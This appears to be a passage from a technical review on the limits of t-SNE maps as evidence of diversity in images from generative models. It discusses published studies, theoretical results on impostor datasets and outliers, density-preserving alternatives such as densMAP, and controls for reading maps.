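Ullah and colleagues also cite their FID values as evidence against severe collapse, but the last checkpoint in the microtubule study also had a low FID. Some of the spread between dots could also come from the background, if the mapped images included it. The Arabidopsis plants stood on a blue mat that looked different from photograph to photograph, and the generator imprinted the mat's pattern on the leaves. Recomputing the pairwise similarities with the background removed would show how much the plants themselves differ.

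### Colonoscopy images

In *Colonoscopic image synthesis with generative adversarial network* (2022), Yoon, Kong and colleagues generated images of sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, easily missed growths that can develop into bowel cancer. They trained StyleGAN2 on 203 images and used its output as extra training data for a lesion detector. To check the output, they mapped 200 real and 200 generated images with t-SNE, after resizing them to 224 × 224 pixels, using a perplexity of 30 and 1,000 steps. The two groups did not separate on the map, and they concluded that the generated images reflected the real distribution.

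A second map compared the real images with rotated, flipped and cropped versions of real images, and the two groups were separate. Yoon and colleagues took this to mean that such simple changes do not approximate the real distribution. But the altered images show real lesions from the same collection, so the separation probably comes from their orientation and framing. The researchers do not name a feature extractor for either map. If t-SNE compared raw pixels, the maps are weak evidence of how much the lesions vary.

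Copying would also produce overlap, since the generator was trained on only 203 images and the dots for real images came from the same collection. The researchers had collected another 130 lesion images after the training set was complete, and they could have used these as the baseline in a search for copies.

The map did not rule out repetition either. The detector did slightly worse with 2,400 added images than with 1,800 (average precision of 0.938 against 0.945), and Yoon and colleagues suggest partial mode collapse as a possible reason. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence of collapse. A direct test would have been to compare the mean pairwise similarity of the 200 generated images with that of the 200 real ones, in feature space rather than on the map.

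## What a t-SNE map cannot show about diversity

The researchers who mapped plants, lesions and textures judged variety partly by how widely the dots for generated images spread. This is unreliable because t-SNE discards the overall level of similarity before it places any dots, so a class of near-copies and a varied class can have exactly the same map.

### Two changes that leave the map the same

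The features affect the map only through the neighbour probabilities, so any change to the features that preserves those probabilities also preserves the map. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses two such changes.

Suppose every distance in the dataset shrinks to a fraction c of its old value. If every bandwidth shrinks by the same fraction, the weight of each neighbour stays the same:

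exp(−(cd)² / 2(cσ)²) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Perplexity depends only on the probabilities, so the search for the right bandwidth leads to cσ instead of σ.

Adding a constant C to every squared distance also makes no difference:

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The factor exp(−C / 2σ²) appears in the weight of every neighbour of an image and in the sum of those weights, so it cancels when the algorithm divides each weight by the sum.

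Since the squared distance is 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity), dividing all squared distances by 10 has the following effect on the similarities.

| Pair of images | Similarity in a varied class | Similarity in a collapsed class |
|---|---|---|
| Two sitting beagles | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Sitting and standing | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Sitting and running | 0.20 | 0.92 |

A generator can collapse without changing the t-SNE map. This happens if all its image vectors come to share a component that makes up 90 per cent of each vector's squared length, and the old differences remain only in the other 10 per cent. The mean pairwise similarity would then rise from, say, 0.40 to 0.94, but the map would stay the same.

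The result is exact if the change applies to every pair of images in the run, which is possible when a researcher maps one class by itself. Reducing the features with PCA first doesn't affect the rule for shrinking distances, but it makes the rule for adding a constant only approximate. In a test with 1,000 points from two clusters, Bergam and colleagues still found similar maps for datasets that differed greatly in how strongly they were clustered.

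Real generators rarely shrink all distances equally. If a generator stops producing images of running beagles, for example, some images get different neighbours and the map will probably change. The algebra shows that a severe loss of variety can leave no trace on a map, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### A collapsed class beside a varied one

Putting real and generated images on the same map can still hide low diversity in the generated images. Suppose the generated beagles form a tight group, the real beagles form a wide one, and the two are far apart in feature space. If each group has many more images than the perplexity, t-SNE assigns nearly all of each image's neighbor probability to its own group. The algebra then applies to each group almost separately, so shrinking the generated group in feature space hardly changes its size on the map.

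This is only a tendency, because some probability always crosses between the groups, and more does when they overlap. But the tendency can be strong. In one example from Distill's guide, one cluster is ten times as wide as another, yet the two look about the same size on the map. The bandwidths caused this distortion by expanding dense groups and contracting sparse ones. Squeezing many dimensions into two did not cause it, because the data were already two-dimensional.

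Another example in the guide resembles a collapsed generator whose images lie in the middle of the real ones. It has two groups of 75 points with the same centre in 50 dimensions, one 50 times as tight as the other. At a perplexity of 30, the map correctly places the tight group inside the wide one but greatly exaggerates its size. At a perplexity of 50, the map shows the wide group as a ring. A joint map can therefore reveal a tight group, but the group's area on the map does not measure its variety.

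### More copies than the perplexity

Exact duplicates can make the perplexity setting impossible to meet. Suppose a set of 200 images contains 61 identical copies of one beagle picture. Each copy has 60 others at distance 0, and these have a weight of 1 at any bandwidth. As the bandwidth shrinks towards 0, the weights of all other images vanish and each of the 60 copies gets a probability of 1/60. The perplexity, or effective number of neighbours, is then 60, and widening the bandwidth only raises it, so no bandwidth can give a perplexity of 30.

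Bergam and colleagues define the bandwidth as the value that comes closest to the target, and in this case that value is 0. In practice, programs usually stop searching after a fixed number of attempts and use the tiny bandwidth they have reached. Either way, the copies share their probability equally, and all 61 dots may land on practically the same spot. A reader could then mistake almost a third of the dataset for a single image.

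If the 61 images are near-copies rather than exact copies, t-SNE can find a bandwidth small enough to give each image about 30 effective neighbours, selected by tiny differences. The group may then spread over as much of the map as images of 61 different beagles would. It is therefore best to merge exact duplicates before making the map and to print the number of copies beside the dot.

### What a clump means

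A clump on the map consists of images that are closer to one another than to the rest, but the difference may be very small. Bergam and colleagues measure the separation of clusters with the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

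averaged over all points. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 when there is hardly any separation.

For any dataset with well-separated clusters, there is provably an "impostor" dataset with a silhouette score arbitrarily close to 0 and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps. The construction shrinks all squared distances and adds a constant. Suppose a generator makes beagles in two poses, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 within a pose and 0.50 between poses. For unit-length embeddings, the squared distances are 0.2 and 1.0. Multiplying them by 0.05 and adding 0.97 gives 0.98 within a pose and 1.02 between poses, so the poses are barely separated, but the possible t-SNE maps are the same.

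| Set of images | Similarity within a pose | Similarity between poses | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong clusters | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Impostor | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

Both sets give the same two clumps. In the first set, images within a clump are near-duplicates, while in the second they are barely more alike than images from different clumps. The tight clusters on the ChimeraLoRA map could likewise come from either strong or weak resemblance among their images.

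The researchers also built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The impostor's t-SNE map was practically indistinguishable from the original's, although the clusters in its data were much weaker. The order of the distances was unchanged, so every cell kept the same nearest neighbours in the same order. A clump on the map is therefore reasonable evidence about which images are most alike, but not about how alike they are.

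### Different maps from nearly the same images

Conversely, tiny changes to the features can produce completely different maps. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any two maps t-SNE can produce from n points, there are two datasets that give those maps and have almost the same distances. They demonstrated this with 200 points, all at a distance of 1 from one another. Small changes to the distances gave strikingly different maps, even though the squared distances in any two versions differed by at most 1 per cent. For feature vectors of length one, a squared distance of 1 corresponds to a similarity of 0.50, and a 1 per cent change moves the similarity by only 0.005.

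The researchers chose these changes deliberately, and random changes would probably do less damage. The result is still a reason for caution with varied classes, because images that differ in many independent ways tend to be about equally far apart. Small differences in cropping or compression could then affect the pattern on the map more than differences between dogs do.

In the extreme case, all the distances between data points are equal. Li and Mossel prove that the best possible t-SNE map of more than three such points puts them all on a single spot. Equal distances give equal neighbour probabilities at every bandwidth, so a perfect map would need equal distances between all its dots. On a plane, at most three separate dots can be equally far apart, so a map with more dots can meet this requirement only by putting them all in the same place.

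The ideal t-SNE map is a single spot both for a class with the highest possible Vendi Score and for a class of identical images.

The neighbour probabilities in t-SNE contain no information about the images if the perplexity is at least the number of images minus one. This happens, for example, when a researcher maps 31 images at the common default perplexity of 30.

In practice, t-SNE maps rarely shrink visibly to a point. Li and Mossel ran t-SNE at a perplexity of 30 on random points from high-dimensional spheres, which are almost equally far apart. The final map did not shrink noticeably for points in 20 dimensions, and shrinking appeared only in a test with 100,000 dimensions. Li and Mossel explain that a low perplexity reduces the bandwidths, which magnifies the small remaining differences in distance. Even when a map does shrink, plotting software usually enlarges it to fill the frame.

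A varied class more commonly appears as evenly spread dots. Distill's guide shows this pattern for 500 random points in 100 dimensions at a perplexity of 30, and notes that it correctly reflects the nearly equal spacing of the data. However, a class whose pairwise similarities are all close to 0.95 can produce the same pattern as one whose similarities are all close to 0.20.

Overlap between real and generated dots is also uncertain evidence. Li and Mossel prove that if many points lie at random on a high-dimensional sphere, any two-dimensional map places almost every point very close to some point that was far from it in the data. A generated dot on top of a real one may therefore represent a very different image.

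### How one image can hide the clusters

A t-SNE map without clumps does not rule out repetition. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. When they added a single point at the average of the data, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map but remained visible on a PCA map.

The added point does so much damage because it is the nearest neighbour of most other points. The same can happen with images. Suppose 200 pictures of beagles have a similarity of 0.49 to one another, and another picture, of a very typical beagle, has a similarity of 0.70 to each of them. At a perplexity of 30, each of the 200 images would give about 49 per cent of its probability to the typical beagle and split the rest among the other 199. Differences in pose would then have much less influence on the map.

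Bergam and colleagues prove that at a perplexity of 1, one added point can make the maps of clustered and unclustered data identical. The effect was weaker but still serious in a more realistic test with 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 artificial points close to the averages of large groups of articles roughly halved the map's silhouette score. A single added point affected UMAP less, but several could change the shape of its clusters considerably.

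These were deliberate attacks, but a generator might produce similar images without an attack, because strong guidance pulls its output towards a prototype. To check for this, a researcher can count how often each image is the nearest neighbour of another. If one image comes up far more often than the rest, the researcher can redraw the map without it and see whether clumps appear.

### Stray images

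t-SNE limits how far the dot for a badly distorted picture can lie from the others, because even an outlier's neighbour probabilities add up to 1. If the dot were too far away, its probabilities on the map would be much lower than those in feature space, and the resulting attraction would pull it back.

Bergam and colleagues measure the gap between an outlier and all other dots, and divide it by the largest distance between any two of those other dots (or by 1, if that distance is smaller than 1). They prove that on a finished map of many points, this ratio cannot be much higher than 3.27. In their experiments it was rarely above 0.2. For comparison, images in a collapsed class with similarities of 0.99 are typically 0.14 apart. A picture of pure noise with a similarity of 0 to all of them is 1.41 away, ten times as far.

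The researchers also mapped 5,050 records of financial activity, of which 50 were fraudulent and lay outside the main group. The t-SNE map mixed these 50 with the rest, while a PCA map kept most of them apart. UMAP hides outliers too, and tends to put them deeper inside clusters than t-SNE does.

A t-SNE map with no stray dots is therefore no evidence that all the generated images are good. A better way to find distorted images is to sort the generated images by distance to their nearest real neighbours in feature space and look at the ones with the largest distances.

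### What t-SNE does preserve

Clusters on a map can still be meaningful despite these failures. If the data have clear clusters, t-SNE will usually show them, for reasons given in two sets of proofs.

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, studied early exaggeration, the first phase of a t-SNE run. They prove that under suitable settings, each cluster's dots contract exponentially fast into a small ball. The standard settings meet their conditions for up to about 20,000 points. They argue, but do not prove, that two clusters are extremely unlikely to share a centre if the dots start at random positions.

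They also argue that, with strong exaggeration and small steps, the number of clusters on the map equals the number in the data. They define a cluster by neighbour probabilities, not distances. An impostor has the same neighbour probabilities as the original, so by this definition it is just as strongly clustered. This result and the one from the impostor datasets are therefore both correct, but a test for mode collapse needs the distances.

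*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) proves that the clusters separate if the data meet two conditions. Each cluster ℓ has a typical squared distance b_ℓ, and γ is a tolerance for the whole dataset of n points.

- **Within a cluster:** no two points have a squared distance below b_ℓ/(1 + γ), and every point has at least 51 per cent of its cluster within a squared distance of b_ℓ.
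- **Between clusters:** squared distances are at least (1 + γ ln n) times the larger of the two clusters' typical values.

If no cluster is smaller than a tenth of the average cluster size, early exaggeration very probably gives a map on which dots from the same cluster are at most half as far apart as dots from different clusters.

For 200 images with b_ℓ = 0.4 and γ = 0.05, no pair within a cluster may have a similarity above 0.81, and pairs from different clusters must be below about 0.75. The gap can thus be quite small, which is a strength of t-SNE. But the guarantee does not cover a class in which some images repeat and others vary, because the first condition rules out clusters that mix near-copies with ordinary images. If just one pair in such a cluster had a similarity of 0.995, γ would have to be at least 39, and squared distances between clusters would have to be at least 83, which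 is impossible because the maximum for vectors of length one is 4.

Arora and colleagues also prove a result that is closer to the case of a collapsed generator. When two equally common groups have the same centre and one is between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as the other, t-SNE makes nearly all of the tighter group visible as a cluster. If a generator makes only the most typical beagles, its images could therefore show up as a clump among the real ones.

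These proofs describe the map at the end of early exaggeration, and the rest of the run can change it considerably. Li and Mossel tested a complete run on 1,000 points from two opposite caps of a 20-dimensional sphere. The final map separated the caps correctly, but the positions of dots within each cap showed almost nothing about which points were close together on the sphere. So separate clumps can be real even if the arrangement inside them is meaningless.

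### Why ignoring a constant can be useful

t-SNE cancels any constant added to every squared distance. This also has a benefit, because random noise in many features adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Suppose each of 768 features receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. This adds about 2 × 768 × 0.02² = 0.61 to the squared distance between any two images. For images originally at a distance of 1, the added amount varies by only about 0.06 from pair to pair. Squared distances of 0.4 and 1.0 become roughly 1.0 and 1.6, and t-SNE cancels the shared increase of about 0.6.

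Bergam and colleagues illustrate this with two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose, the distances became more alike, but the t-SNE map hardly changed. De Bodt and colleagues say this is why neighbour-based methods often give more useful maps than methods that try to reproduce all the distances, which may be too similar to show on a plane.

Discarding the common part of the distances makes it easier to find groups in noisy data, but it is a drawback for measuring diversity because it removes much of the relevant information.

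### Maps that keep relative density

Some newer methods are designed to keep dense groups small on the map, including den-SNE, which extends t-SNE, and densMAP, which extends UMAP. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (2021) explains that densMAP computes two local radii for each point, its average distance to its neighbours in feature space and the same average on the map. densMAP then adds a term to UMAP's objective that rewards a high correlation between the logarithms of the two radii.

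*DR-SNE* (Kazanskii, 2026) compared these methods on three artificial clusters with equal numbers of points but different widths. The table shows how well each map preserved the relative spread of the points, the ranking of points by density, and the neighbourhoods. A value of 1 is perfect in every column.

| Method | Relative spread | Density ranking | Neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.997 |
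| UMAP | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.969 |
| den-SNE | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.991 |
| densMAP | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.953 |
| DR-SNE | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.965 |

The low values for t-SNE and UMAP confirm that the size of a cluster on their maps is a poor guide to its spread. DR-SNE's high value in the first column is unsurprising, because it is Kazanskii's own method and optimises that quantity. The density ranking is a more independent test, and den-SNE and densMAP did best on it. However, on a set of handwritten digits, every method scored close to 0 on the density ranking, even though densMAP, den-SNE and DR-SNE all scored above 0.9 for relative spread. A method that does well on simple clusters may therefore not do well on photographs.

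When Kazanskii raised the weight of DR-SNE's density term from 0.001 to 0.1 on a set of blood cells, the score for relative spread rose from 0.77 to nearly 1, but the score for neighbourhoods fell from 0.93 to 0.81. *ScaleMAP* (2026) proposes rescaling all the forces between dots in the same way, instead of adding a density term. This is meant to restore density without disturbing the neighbourhoods.

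Density-preserving maps such as den-SNE and densMAP can make a collapsed group look smaller than a varied one beside it, but they do not show the absolute level of variety. The correlation they use does not change when all distances are multiplied by the same number, so a collapsed class mapped by itself could still look varied.

The correlation also does not measure how large the differences in radius are. If the real images had a local radius ten times that of the generated ones, a map that showed it as only twice as large could still have a perfect correlation. A reader could safely conclude from that map that the generated images were more tightly packed, but not by how much.

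### Controls for reading a map

The most useful control is a map of real images alone. Suppose a researcher has 200 real photographs of beagles and 100 generated ones. They can randomly split the real photographs into halves A and B, keeping all photographs of the same dog in one half. They can then make two maps with the same settings, one of A and B and one of A and the generated images. Clumps and gaps between A and B show how much difference to expect by chance.

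A blind test makes this comparison stricter. The researcher makes 19 maps from different random splits of the real photographs and one map of real and generated images, all with two colours and equal numbers of dots. A colleague who does not know which map is which picks the odd one out. A guess would be right 5 per cent of the time. If the colleague cannot find it, the map is little evidence of a difference, but the generated class could still be collapsed, because t-SNE evens out the sizes of groups.

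t-SNE needs to be run from several random starts at each of several perplexities, such as five starts at each of 5, 15, 30 and 50. In one of Distill's examples, a knotted loop, five runs at a perplexity of 2 gave several different shapes, while five runs at 50 looked the same. The best perplexity also depends on the number of images. With three clusters of 50 points, a perplexity of 50 correctly showed which clusters were far apart, but with 200 points per cluster, none of the tested values did. de Bodt and colleagues recommend reporting the range of settings tried.

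A pattern that appears in every t-SNE run is unlikely to come from the random starting positions, but it may still exaggerate a weak difference. An impostor dataset produces the same maps as the original for every random start and perplexity.

The groups on a map should be equal in size, and each should have several times as many images as the perplexity value. If there are 1,000 generated images and 100 real ones, the researcher can draw several random sets of 100 generated images and map each set with the real ones. de Bodt and colleagues also advise using small, partly transparent dots and plotting them in random order, so that one group does not cover another.

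Each visual impression then needs a check in the original feature space, before any reduction with PCA.

| Pattern on the map | Check in the original features |
|---|---|
| A clump of generated dots | List the images, look at them, and compare their pairwise similarities with the threshold for near-duplicates |
| Generated dots as widely spread as real ones | Compare mean pairwise similarity and the Vendi Score for sets of equal size |
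| A gap in the generated dots | For the real images in the gap, compare the distance to the nearest generated image with the distance to the nearest image in the other real half |
| Overlap between real and generated dots | Compare the coverage of half A by the generated images with its coverage by half B |
| No stray dots | Sort the generated images by distance to their nearest real neighbours |

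De Bodt and colleagues advise against any further analysis of a map's two-dimensional coordinates, because it would treat the map's distortions as facts about the data. The average distance between dots on the map, or the area they cover, is therefore not a diversity score.

A reader can also measure how far to trust a particular part of the map, for example by finding each image's ten nearest neighbours in feature space and counting how many are also among its ten nearest dots. If the count is only two or three for most images in a clump, the clump is poor evidence that those images resemble each other. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes software that displays such distortions on the map itself. In an atlas of worm cells, the software was used to highlight neighbourhoods that the map had split and to measure how much densMAP reduced the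 distortion compared with UMAP.
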